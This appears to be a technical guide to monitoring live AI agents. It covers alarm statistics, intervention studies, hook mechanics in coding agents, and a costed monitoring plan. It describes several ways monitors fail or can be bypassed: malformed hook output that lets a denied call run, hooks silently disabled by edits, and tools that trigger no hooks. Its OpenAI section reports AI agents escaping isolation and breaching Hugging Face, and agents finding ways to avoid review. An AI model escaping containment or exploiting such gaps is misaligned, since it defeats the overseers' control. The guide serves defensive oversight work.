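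*E-valuator* (2025) applies sequential testing to agents. After each step, it uses the scores so far to test whether the run will end in a wrong answer, aiming to limit the chance of ever flagging a run that would have succeeded. Such a test still needs a good model of how scores behave in successful runs. If the agent changes, the operator has to check again that the limit holds.

### How the failure rate changes what an alarm means

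For a monitor with 60% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate per run, whether most alarms are correct depends on how often the agent fails. The table shows the monitor's alarms over 1,000 runs.

| Failing runs | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 300 | 25 | 92% |
| 100 | 60 | 45 | 57% |
| 20 | 12 | 49 | 20% |
| 5 | 3 | 50 | 6% |

Many test sets resemble the top row, while a useful agent in daily work should be closer to the bottom. If an update reduces failures from 100 to 20 per 1,000 runs, the share of the same monitor's alarms that are correct falls from more than half to one in five. For half the alarms to be correct after the update, the monitor's false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1.2%.

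### Matching the response to the harm

Whether an alarm that is right 20% of the time is good enough depends on what happens next.

| Response | Harm if the alarm is wrong |
|---|---|
| Record the event | Storage, and a reviewer's time if someone reads it |
| Remind the model | A few tokens, and possibly a distraction from sound work |
| Call a stronger model | Extra cost and delay, and possibly bad advice |
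| Block a call | A delay, or a failed task if the call was necessary |
| Roll back to an earlier step | Useful work lost and repeated |
| Ask a person | The person's time, and a run that waits for an answer |
| Stop the run | A task that would have succeeded |

Let *q* be the share of alarms that are correct, *b* the average benefit of responding in a failing run and *h* the average harm in a healthy one. Responding pays off if *qb* > (1 − *q*)*h*, or

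*q* > *h* / (*b* + *h*).

If a reminder is worth 50 cents in a failing run and costs 5 cents in a healthy one, reminders pay off when more than 9% of alarms are correct. If stopping a run saves $1 when the run is failing but destroys a result worth $20 when it is healthy, stopping pays off only when more than 95% of alarms are correct. With 20 failures per 1,000 runs, the monitor above would be accurate enough to trigger reminders. Using it to stop runs would save $12 per 1,000 runs but destroy results worth $980.

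One monitor can therefore have several alarm levels, such as a low one for logging and a high one for stopping. Estimating the benefit *b* requires testing the response itself. For example, LoopRoute rescued many looping runs by having a larger model take over, while refusing duplicate calls from Qwen3-8B barely changed its success rate.

### Actions that cannot be undone

The calculation changes when the next action could do permanent damage. El Hamraoui and colleagues call a write irreversible if, at the time of recovery, the agent has no operation that restores the earlier state using the information it then has. By this definition, whether an action is reversible can depend on the harness. An agent can restore an overwritten README if the harness saved a copy, but not if the old text is gone.

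A check that reads the payment tool's result can't stop a refund agent from paying the wrong customer, however accurate it is, because the money has already left. The harness has to check the proposed call and hold it until the check finishes. A false alarm at this point usually only delays the refund, so it makes sense to accept more false alarms for payments than for file searches.

The monitor in *AgentTether* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies this principle to one of its signals. It measures how far an action's meaning is from the task and the current guidance. A destructive action counts as suspicious at a distance of 0.35, most others at 0.50, and a request for information at 0.55. A model then reviews the high-risk cases. The monitor acts after a tool returns or the agent writes a message, so the lower threshold for destructive actions can prevent further damage but cannot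 stop the first destructive call.

El Hamraoui and colleagues built a module for recovering from drift around a small model with 2 billion parameters. The module works backwards from a suspected step until it finds several steps in a row that fit the task. If the agent only read data after it drifted, the harness rolls back the history. If the agent wrote anything, a person takes over.

The rollback test used 40 AppWorld tasks with a planted instruction that drew the agent away from its task. Without recovery, the agent's completion score was 0%. Rolling back raised it to 27.5%, compared with 35.3% for an agent that never saw the instruction. When the instruction was still in the environment after the rollback, the module also had to warn the agent about it. With GPT-4o as the agent, the score was 35.0%, compared with 42.5% without drift. With GPT-4o mini, it was 7.5%, compared with 20.0%,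 partly because the weaker agent often failed to use the warning.

An outside detector supplied the suspected step in these tests, so the tests measure recovery and not detection. Training did little to improve the small model's judgment of which writes were reversible. An operator can avoid relying on that judgment by labelling each tool as reversible or irreversible in advance and treating unlabelled tools as irreversible. The operator can also make some actions reversible, for instance by holding outgoing emails for ten minutes.

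### Repairing a wrong answer before delivery

After checking reported totals and required calls, Dubey tested what to tell an agent whose answer was wrong. Of 120 runs, 55 had a wrong answer that a check had flagged. The harness returned each of these runs to its last fact-gathering step, and the agent continued from there with instructions that differed between versions of the test.

| What the agent received | Runs recovered | *p*-value against resampling | Model calls per recovery |
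|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new (resampling) | 16% | | 14.7 |
| The name of the failed check | 45% | 0.0005 | 6.4 |
| A general instruction to check again | 36% | 0.0347 | 5.8 |
| The finding, including values | 36% | 0.0192 | 8.1 |
| An instruction to use the calculator | 28% | 0.17 | 7.2 |
| An adaptive choice of repair | 21% | 0.61 | 10.6 |

Resampling controls for luck, since a model's output varies and some wrong runs come out right on a second attempt without any help. Only the 29-point difference between 16% with resampling and 45% with the failed check named counts as an effect of naming the check. Every method started from the same prefix of the same run, so none got easier tasks, and Dubey averaged three independent repeats. A separate scorer judged whether the new answer was right, and the repair prompt never contained its verdict.

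Testing five methods raises the chance of a false positive, just as checking a run at many steps does. If none of the methods were better than resampling and the tests were independent, there would be about a 23% chance that at least one reached *p* < 0.05. The Bonferroni correction divides the limit by the number of tests, giving 0.05 / 5 = 0.01. Naming the failed check is the only method that meets this stricter limit. The general instruction and the detailed finding may also help, but the evidence for them is weaker. The tests compare each method only with resampling, so they don't show that naming the check is better than these two.

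Giving the agent the detailed finding recovered no more runs than only naming the check, even though the finding contained the correct total in 26 of the 55 runs.

Over all 120 runs, naming the failed check raised task success from 52% to 73% and added about one model call per run. No correct run became wrong, because the checks had flagged no correct answers. The statistical monitor also flags healthy runs, so using it as the trigger would have put some correct runs at risk.

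Rolling back and trying again does not suit every failure. In another test, Dubey planted five types of failure in 25 live runs and had the harness attempt a repair after every behavioural alarm. A retry fixed four of the five runs that had drifted from their goal and none of the others. If a tool is broken, the agent gets the same broken result when it retries. The alarm was still useful for looping runs, which ended after 10 steps instead of 30.

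### LivePlan and advice during coding runs

*Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) describes LivePlan, which advises a coding agent while it works. LivePlan decides whether to intervene separately from choosing what advice to give. Before each proposed step runs, fixed rules check it in a few milliseconds. If a rule fires, the harness adds a standard message or asks a stronger model for advice about the next step. It calls that model only if at least five steps have passed since the model last gave advice.

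The response depends on the problem. LivePlan blocks an action if it skips a required phase, such as submitting a fix without testing it, or continues a cycle of repeated actions or thoughts. After five blocks in a row, it lets the action through so that the run cannot stall forever. For a single repeated action or a long stretch in one phase, it gives advice without blocking the action.

A long stretch means more than seven consecutive steps of the same kind, such as reading code. Liu and colleagues chose this threshold based on runs without LivePlan, where the longest stretch averaged 5.64 steps in solved tasks and 7.61 in unsolved ones. These averages are close, so the rule probably also fires in many healthy runs, which is a good reason to use it only for advice.

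The table gives the share of Python tasks solved on SWE-bench Pro.

| Agent's model | No advice | Standard messages only | Advisor every five steps | LivePlan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 21.8% | 25.0% | 28.8% | 34.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.2% | 18.9% | 26.1% | 28.4% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 52.5% | 54.2% | 54.5% | 58.0% |

LivePlan and the scheduled advisor used the same stronger models, so model access does not explain the difference between them. LivePlan's rules helped mainly by leaving more healthy runs alone. Across the three agents, LivePlan lost 11 tasks that the unassisted agent had solved, compared with 44 for the scheduled advisor. The scheduled advisor solved slightly more of the tasks that the unassisted agent had failed, 99 compared with 92.

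Some of these gains and losses are due to chance. When Liu and colleagues ran the unassisted agents twice, 12% to 20% of tasks had different outcomes. On the tasks with the same outcome both times, LivePlan's gains were smaller, at 7.2, 9.9 and 3.4 percentage points. The average cost per task stayed at 24 cents with MiniMax-M2.5 but rose from 5 to 15 cents with DeepSeek-V3, partly because the agent stopped skipping tests and took more steps.

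Even with advice, 34% of LivePlan's finished runs on SWE-bench Pro still contained a problem of the kind LivePlan blocks, down from 56% without it. In those runs, the agents either could not follow the advice or ignored it until they reached the limit of five blocks.

Correct advice can also disrupt a run that was going well. In one case, the rules flagged MiniMax-M2.5 at step 14 for reading too long. The advisor correctly named all five parts of the fix, and the agent started editing. At step 56 the agent undid one of the correct changes, and it later submitted an incomplete fix. In a run without LivePlan, the agent kept reading until step 24 and then solved the task.

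### When better behaviour does not solve more tasks

An agent can correct its behaviour after a reminder and still fail at its task. Yang and colleagues tested four kinds of live help from their monitor, ToolPulse, in 1,080 bug-fixing runs and compared them with 270 unassisted runs. Short reminders changed the agent's behaviour most, leading to a real correction after 67.8% of the alarms that counted as valid. But the agent fixed the bug in only 105 of 270 runs with these reminders, compared with 101 of 270 without help. The other three kinds of help led to between 99 and 104 fixes.

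An agent that escapes a loop may still not know how to fix the bug. Reminders can also interrupt a sensible recovery. In a pilot study for ToolPulse, an unassisted agent found that a testing package was missing and installed it. With reminders after each error, the agent first tried to write code that avoided the package and installed it only after more failures.

*Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) uses a similar fixed-rule detector as part of a larger package. The detector looks for patterns such as a command that keeps failing in the same way, or repeated reading without an edit. The harness then sends the agent a reminder to try something else. Neither the detection nor the reminder needs a model call. The package also shortens old tool results as the context fills up, and corrects or blocks a few predictable command mistakes.

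With a context limit of 20,480 tokens, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B solved 72 of 169 tasks with the package and 43 without it. With a limit of 262,144 tokens, it solved 101 with the package and 102 without. Under the smaller limit, the detector found a problem in 31 of the 169 runs, while the harness shortened old results in 140. Shortening therefore probably explains most of the gain. The result does not show that the detector's reminders help, because Lewis did not test the detector separately. Lewis proposes doing so next.

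### Diagnosing a failed run and trying again

AgentTether starts after a run has failed. In one banking task, an agent had to deposit a $25 cheque before closing an account. It left the amount out of the deposit call, so the deposit failed and the agent could not close the account. When the agent diagnosed its own run, it attributed the failure to the account information and repeated the faulty call.

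Zhao and colleagues link the steps of the failed run into a graph, connecting those that share data or an error. Two detectors look for unusual parts of the graph, and a model works backwards from there to the likely cause. At the start of its next attempt, the agent gets short guidance that names the type of action that went wrong without giving exact values. A record of fixed and remaining problems carries over between attempts.

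The agent, Qwen3.7-max, had initially failed 123 customer-service tasks, 83 of them in banking. Each method could try up to three more times.

| Method | All tasks repaired (of 123) | Banking tasks repaired (of 83) |
|---|---|---|
| Retry without feedback | 53 | 22 |
| Feedback on the outcome only | 48 | 17 |
| The agent's own reflection | 55 | 22 |
| AgentTether's diagnosis | 74 | 39 |
| Diagnosis and live reminders | 85 | 49 |

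AgentTether repaired 69% of the tasks in total, but simply retrying repaired 43%, so the total would be misleading without that control. Telling the agent its run's score worked no better than telling it nothing.

The live reminders are there because agents stop following guidance as a run goes on. Zhao and colleagues checked 173 retries that had received only the diagnosis. After five tool calls, 71% had not broken any of its instructions. That share was below half after 13 calls, and after eight on banking tasks.

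In the banking domain, adding the reminders repaired 13 tasks that the diagnosis alone did not, but lost three that the diagnosis alone had repaired. In the other two domains combined, the reminders gained three tasks and lost two. The three lost banking tasks averaged 29 interventions each, compared with 11 for the 13 gained. When warnings kept appearing around an action that the task required, the agent sometimes replanned instead of taking it. This happened even though AgentTether enforces gaps between interventions, so a harness could also limit the total number of warnings about the same action and ask a person once it reaches the limit.

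Retrying is harder outside a benchmark. Zhao and colleagues knew which runs had failed because the benchmark scored every run. The benchmark's database can also be restored before another attempt, but a real bank could not simply rerun a task after the agent closed the wrong account.

The results of these designs cannot be ranked, because they start from different runs and count different things.

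| Design | When it acts | What the success figure counts | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dubey's repair | Before a wrong total is delivered | Wrong answers corrected | A fresh attempt from the same step |
| LivePlan | Before each step runs | All coding tasks solved | The agent without advice |
| Lewis's package | Throughout the run | All coding tasks solved | The same harness without the package |
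| AgentTether | After a failure and during retries | Failed service tasks repaired | The same number of retries without feedback |

### Testing a response before using it

Acting on an accurate failure detector's predictions can make an agent worse. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to predict failure with an AUROC of 0.94 on held-out tasks. When it predicted failure, the harness either undid the last action or added a warning. On HotPotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, MiniMax-M2.1 answered 64% correctly without interventions and at most 38.5% with them. GLM-4.7 scored 70.3% without interventions and between 66.7% and 70.3% with them.

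The net effect depends on three rates. Let *p* be the agent's failure rate without help, *r* the share of failures that the intervention turns into successes, and *d* the share of successes that it turns into failures. Then

change in success rate = *pr* − (1 − *p*)*d*,

which is positive only if *p* > *d* / (*r* + *d*).

Vasudev and colleagues propose estimating these rates by running about 50 tasks with and without the intervention. In their pilot on ALFWorld, Qwen3-8B failed 89% of tasks, *r* was about 12% and *d* about 56%. With those values of *r* and *d*, the intervention should help if the agent fails more than 82% of the time, and the formula predicts a gain of 4.5 points at the pilot's failure rate. On the full set of 202 tasks, adding warnings raised success from 5.8% to 8.6%. If *r* and *d* stayed the same for an agent that failed only 40% of the time, its success rate would fall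 by 29 points.

Such a pilot can reveal serious harm but not a small gain. With an 11% success rate, 50 tasks contain only about five successes, so the estimate of *d* is rough. The estimate also counts successes that would have become failures on a second attempt anyway. Running the unassisted agent twice on the same tasks measures how often this happens.

Reducing *d* can matter more than predicting failure slightly better. In Dubey's repair experiment, *d* was zero, so the repair could help even an agent that rarely failed.

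## Running a monitor beside a live agent

A monitor's location limits how it can respond. A check inside the harness can hold a call until the check finishes. A separate process that reads events while the agent works can only affect later calls. A job that reads stored runs from a queue can at most keep a bad result from reaching the user.

### A two-second judge in three positions

Suppose a model judge takes two seconds per reading, and a run has 100 steps of ten seconds each. Without monitoring, the run takes 1,000 seconds. At step 60, the agent tries to delete the wrong folder.

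| | In the harness, before each call | In a parallel process | In a queue after the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added delay | 200 seconds | None | None |
| Verdict on the deletion | Before it happens | Two seconds after it starts | At least 400 seconds after it |
| What the monitor can prevent | The deletion | Later calls | Delivery of the finished work |
| If the monitor crashes | The agent waits or continues unchecked | The agent continues unchecked | Runs wait in the queue |

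An operator can reduce the 20% delay by running the judge only before tool calls that change something. If there are 15 such calls, the delay falls to 30 seconds, and the harness can still block the deletion.

The parallel judge keeps up here because the agent takes longer to complete a step than the judge takes to read it. With one-second steps, a single judge would fall behind. Its verdict on step 40 would arrive 81 seconds into the run, when the agent had finished step 81. Two judges taking alternate steps would keep up, with each verdict about two steps late. Running the judge before every call would lengthen this faster run from 100 to 300 seconds.

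Coding agents such as Codex, Claude Code and GitHub Copilot let operators attach a monitor through hooks, which are scripts that the harness runs at set points, such as before or after a tool call. Codex normally waits for a hook to finish before the agent continues. Since version 0.148.0, released in August 2026, hooks can also run in the background, as Daniel Vaughan's *Async Hooks and MCP Tool Hooks in Codex CLI v0.148.0* (2026) explains. A session can run up to eight background hooks at once, so a judge that takes two seconds per step can cover four steps a second. Background hooks cannot block or rewrite a call, and Codex delivers their output only after the current model request or at the user's next turn. OpenClaw receives similar notices about some finished Codex calls, which also cannot block, delay or change a call.

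Background and blocking hooks work well together. A background judge can write its verdict to a file, and a fast blocking hook can read that file before each call. The agent then waits only for the fast hook, which can still block the next call after the judge flags step 60.

In Codex, escalation from a cheap check to an expensive judge has to happen inside one script. According to *Hooks*, part of OpenAI's official Codex documentation, Codex starts all matching hooks for an event at the same time, so a check in one hook can't prevent a judge in another from starting.

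### When the monitor fails

If a blocking check crashes, the harness can "fail open" and run the call anyway, or "fail closed" and refuse it. Codex fails open in at least one case. If a pre-call hook returns certain fields Codex does not support, Codex reports an error and continues the call.

Copilot can also let a call through because of a small mistake in a hook. GitHub warns that Copilot treats invalid hook output as no output. A hook that prints its "deny" decision twice produces two JSON objects, which together are not valid JSON, so Copilot ignores both. The cloud version of Copilot grants all tool permissions in advance, so the call would run there.

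Claude Code's auto mode uses a classifier to decide whether to allow tool calls. According to Anthropic's *Hooks reference*, it can fail closed, meaning that it denies a call when the classifier gives no verdict.

Failing closed is safer but makes the agent depend on the monitor. If a judge fails independently on 0.1% of calls, about 10% of 100-step runs will have at least one refused call. One automatic retry would lower that share to about 0.01%, but it wouldn't help during a longer outage. A sensible compromise is to fail closed only for calls that could do lasting damage. With 15 such calls per run and no retry, about 1.5% of runs would have a call refused because the judge failed.

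A check can also hang. The default time limit for a hook is 600 seconds in Codex and 30 seconds in Copilot. If a blocking judge that normally takes two seconds hangs, it could delay a Codex call by ten minutes, so the operator should set a much shorter limit.

Failures in a parallel monitor are harder to detect because a crashed monitor produces no alarms, and neither does a healthy run. The monitor can record the number of the last step it processed, and the harness can compare that with the current step. If the monitor is more than five steps behind, for example, the harness can pause the agent before its next write. The harness should also store events until the monitor confirms processing them, so a restarted monitor can catch up.

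Maintenance can turn off a monitor too. Codex skips a new or changed hook until someone reviews and trusts it. A developer who edits a hook's definition can therefore disable it by accident, as can an agent with permission to edit the file. Hooks managed by an administrator don't need this review, and users can't turn them off individually.

### Missing tool events

A monitor in a hook can check only the calls that trigger the hook. As of May 2026, OpenAI's documentation for Codex listed shell commands, file edits and calls to tools connected through MCP, a common standard for linking models to outside tools, as triggers. Codex's built-in web search did not trigger hooks, and coverage of its newer shell mechanism was incomplete. OpenAI calls these hooks a guardrail rather than a complete enforcement boundary, because Codex can often do the same work through another tool.

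Missing events can make a monitor raise false alarms or fail to detect real problems. If an agent reads a file, searches the web and reads the file again, a monitor that receives no search events will record two identical calls in a row. If the agent repeats the same web search 50 times, the monitor will record nothing.

Hooks handle failed calls differently across agents. In Codex, the hook that runs after a shell command also runs if the command returned an error. Claude Code and Copilot have separate events for successful and failed calls. An error counter moved from Codex to Claude Code could therefore stay at zero because it runs only after successful calls.

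An operator can find such gaps by running a short test task that uses every tool once, with one deliberate failure for each, and comparing the monitor's log with the harness's transcript. Codex gives each hook the path to the transcript, but OpenAI warns that the format may change. The test is worth repeating after every update.

### State across pauses and compression

The harness runs a command hook as a new process each time, so anything the script keeps in memory disappears between calls. A repeat counter has to store its counts in a file or database.

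The sample script in Daniel Vaughan's *Real-Time Failure Detection for Coding Agents* is supposed to raise an alarm when a shell command keeps producing the same output. It stores fingerprints of earlier outputs in a file whose name contains the current process number. Each hook call is a new process with a new number, so the script would normally find no earlier fingerprints and never detect a loop. Naming the file after the session would fix this, because the session number stays the same between calls.

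Codex also passes a hook the reason a session is starting. The monitor should load the old counts if the session was resumed or its history was compressed, and start from zero if the session is new or cleared. A monitor that uses step durations also has to subtract the time a session was paused, or an overnight break will look like a ten-hour tool call.

OpenClaw's documentation describes two ways to handle loops that continue after compression. Earlier versions had the separate check described above, which ended a run after three identical calls. OpenClaw has since replaced this check and most of its other loop detectors with a single counter, on by default, which compares each call's tool and arguments with those of the previous call. On the third identical call in a row, it adds a note telling the model to change its approach. On the 20th, it refuses the call and ends the turn.

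Only a different call or new user input resets this count, so an agent that made 15 identical calls before compression should get four more before the harness stops it. The new design is simpler but slower to stop a loop that begins after compression, allowing 19 calls where the old check allowed three. Like any simple streak counter, it also misses loops that alternate between different calls.

Counts used to detect loops should not carry over into unrelated work. The earlier OpenClaw design kept a separate history for each run, so that a job scheduled every hour would not look like a loop.

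A judge needs the user's original request, which context compression may shorten or drop. Codex and Claude Code both run hooks before and after compression. A monitor can save the request when the user sends it and include it each time the judge reads the run.

### Joining the steps of subagents

An agent can start subagents to do parts of its task. If three subagents each read the README once, a repeat counter that combines their calls will record three identical reads and may raise a false alarm. Each agent should therefore have its own counter.

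A spending limit, by contrast, has to apply to the run's total spending. If the limit is $5 and three subagents spend $2 each, every subagent is under the limit, but the run has spent $6. A monitor therefore needs one identifier for the run and another for each agent.

Claude Code adds an agent identifier to subagents' tool events. Copilot also adds the parent's identifier when it is known, so a monitor can reconstruct which agent started which. Codex gives subagents' events the parent's session number. Its documentation lists an agent identifier for the event that starts a subagent but not for tool calls, so a monitor that relies only on the session number will mix the steps of the parent and its subagents.

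### Logs, privacy and refitting

A log has to last long enough for someone to use it. When a job ends, Copilot's cloud version discards all files that hooks have written. A logging hook that works on a developer's laptop would lose its logs in the cloud unless it sent them to another server, and the firewall by default blocks servers outside GitHub and Copilot.

The operator has to keep logs at least long enough for the weekly and monthly comparisons. Detecting a fall in success from 90% to 87% takes about 1,770 runs before an update and the same number after it. At 100 runs a day, that is about 36 days of logs, which take up only about 1.4 gigabytes at 400 kilobytes per run.

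Privacy is a stronger reason to delete logs than saving storage space. Tool results can contain customer records, passwords and private code. The operator can keep timings, tool names and error counts for months but delete the text after a few weeks, except for runs under review. A repeat counter can store hashes instead of text, but an ordinary hash does not protect short, predictable values, because someone could hash every possible ten-digit phone number and look for a match. Adding a key to the hash calculation prevents this as long as the key stays secret.

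Statistical monitors also need refitting when the agent changes, since a monitor fitted to one model can fail completely on another. Codex sends the name of the current model with each hook event, and Claude Code has an event for model changes, including changes it makes itself when it resumes a session. A monitor can detect a new tool by comparing tool names with a stored list. Codex doesn't include temperature in the standard fields it sends to hooks, so the operator has to record it separately. An unannounced change by the provider triggers no event, which is one reason to check the false-alarm rate every week.

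After a change, the statistical monitor should only record its scores until it has a new baseline. If the alarm level is set just above the highest score from *n* separate healthy runs, the next healthy run has at most a 1/(*n* + 1) chance of exceeding it, provided the runs are comparable. Keeping the false-alarm rate to at most 5% therefore requires 19 healthy runs, plus the 15 that Dubey's monitor needs for fitting, for a total of 34.

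Daniel Vaughan points out that developers who switch between GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna need a separate baseline for each. That would take 102 healthy runs. Repeat counters and rule checks can stay on during refitting.

### How OpenAI monitors its own agents

OpenAI mostly uses parallel monitoring for its internal agents. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company monitors its frontier models in most settings, including all internal deployments where models use tools. The monitors check for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate evaluations, but are not designed to detect ordinary loops.

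NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* and Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026) describe the system as the company presented it on October 29, 2026. Suspicious cases pass through up to four layers:

1. Small classifiers look for worrying patterns in the model's internals. OpenAI sets them to catch as much as possible, even at the cost of false alarms.
2. A model judge reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use.
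3. An investigating agent reads the full history and can run code in isolation to test what happened.
4. For sensitive work, another automated investigation compares the agent's transcript with network logs and other outside records before it alerts a person.

OpenAI also sends the judge a random 5% of the activity that the classifiers did not flag, because it is still testing whether the classifiers can detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour. If OpenAI sampled steps independently, the judge would receive a single missed bad step only 5% of the time, but if a run contained 20 of them, it would receive at least one 64% of the time.

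For internal Codex traffic and frontier model training, OpenAI skips the classifiers and goes directly to the judge. The judge runs at the end of each turn and whenever the harness compresses the agent's history. OpenAI is moving towards running it at least every 30 minutes. At ten seconds a step, an agent could take 180 steps in that time.

High-priority alerts usually reach the security and training teams within 15 minutes, which is soon enough to interrupt a long attack but too late to stop a single destructive command. Some critical alerts pause the work automatically.

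The availability of people to respond to alerts varies more than the amount of monitoring. According to Diario TI, OpenAI monitors all internal Codex traffic but doesn't send people alerts about it because of false alarms. Alerts from frontier training can wake someone at night, while other alerts wait for working hours. OpenAI is working on a safeguard that would pause an agent if nobody dismissed a critical alert within 30 minutes.

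The best evidence for the system is a live case from September 2026, when a model in a training run found a way to reach the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. The monitors flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning on its frontier models while it strengthened the isolation.

OpenAI also replayed the July 2026 incident in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In the replay, the current monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. In the real incident, OpenAI had not turned on these monitors for the evaluation, so better detection alone would not have helped. OpenAI ran the replay itself and has published no detection rates. METR and Redwood Research tested an earlier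 version of the monitors and found several ways for an agent to avoid review. OpenAI says it has fixed most of them.

Monitoring in parallel during training is also meant to avoid teaching a model to hide its reasoning. A model might learn to do this if OpenAI lowered its reward whenever its reasoning revealed misconduct, so the company leaves the reward unchanged when a monitor raises an alarm, NDTV Profit reports. Training also does not have to wait for each investigation. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains that the company tracks the flags together over the course of training to find behaviour that is getting worse.

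### A monitoring plan for one coding agent

The plan below is for a hypothetical coding agent that completes 100 runs a day, or 700 a week. Each run has 100 steps, and each step takes ten seconds and uses 1,000 tokens, 300 of which the agent writes. The agent uses Claude Fable 5.2 with caching, so a run costs about $3.20 and a week of runs about $2,240. The agent pushes its code to a shared repository once per run.

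The plan rests on these further assumptions:

- Each hook takes 50 milliseconds to start, and one runs before and one after every call.
- Cheap checks trigger the judge in 30% of runs, twice in each. It confirms a problem in half of these runs.
- The triggered judge is Fable 5.2 without caching. It reads the request and the latest 20 steps in two seconds and writes 500 tokens, which costs $0.18.
- The scheduled judge is Claude Haiku 5.5, which reads 25 steps for a quarter of a cent, excluding its short answers.
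- In the weekly batch, Fable 5.2 reads whole runs for $0.40 each and writes 1,000 tokens at the full output price, for a total of $0.44.
- A reviewer costs $60 an hour and needs six minutes per run.

| When | Check | Cost per week | Delay per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every call | Repeats, errors, spending, written rules and telemetry score | Negligible | 10 seconds |
| Steps 25, 50 and 75 | Haiku 5.5 compares recent work with the request | $5.25 | None |
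| After repeated calls, repeated errors or a high telemetry score | Fable 5.2 decides whether the agent is stuck | $75.60 | None |
| Before each push | Fable 5.2 checks the code changes against the request | $126.00 | 2 seconds |
| End of run | Project tests, completion check and required calls | Negligible | 60 seconds |
| Weekly | Fable 5.2 reads the 105 flagged runs and 100 random others | $90.20 | None |
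| Weekly | A person reviews 30 of those runs | $180.00 | None |
| Total | | $477.05 | 72 seconds |

The model calls cost about $297 a week, or 13% of the agent's cost. Human review raises the total to 21%. A Fable 5.2 judge that read the whole prefix at every step would cost $3.99 per run with caching and 500-token answers. That comes to about $2,790 a week, which is more than the agent costs.

Almost all of the ten-second delay comes from starting the scripts. Computing the telemetry score takes about one millisecond per step, and running the rules takes about three milliseconds. A monitor that stays running inside the harness would avoid most of this delay, but a crash in the monitor could also stop the agent.

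The scheduled and triggered judges run in parallel, and their verdicts only trigger a reminder. The push check blocks the call and fails closed, because other people may build on the code as soon as it reaches the shared repository. If a check at the end of the run fails, the harness reports which one and lets the agent try once more before delivering the work.

The team also uses the weekly batch to look for changes in tool use and estimate how many failures the live checks missed. One week's random sample is too small to estimate recall, so the team should combine samples from several weeks. After a change of model, it should compare only runs that used the new model.

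These costs depend most on how often the expensive judge runs. If the cheap checks triggered it in 60% of runs instead of 30%, its weekly cost would double to $151.20, and the team might also have twice as many flagged runs to read. If the agent pushed code ten times per run, the push checks would cost $1,260 a week. To reduce that cost, the harness could let the agent push to a private branch without a check and call the judge only when the agent asks to merge.
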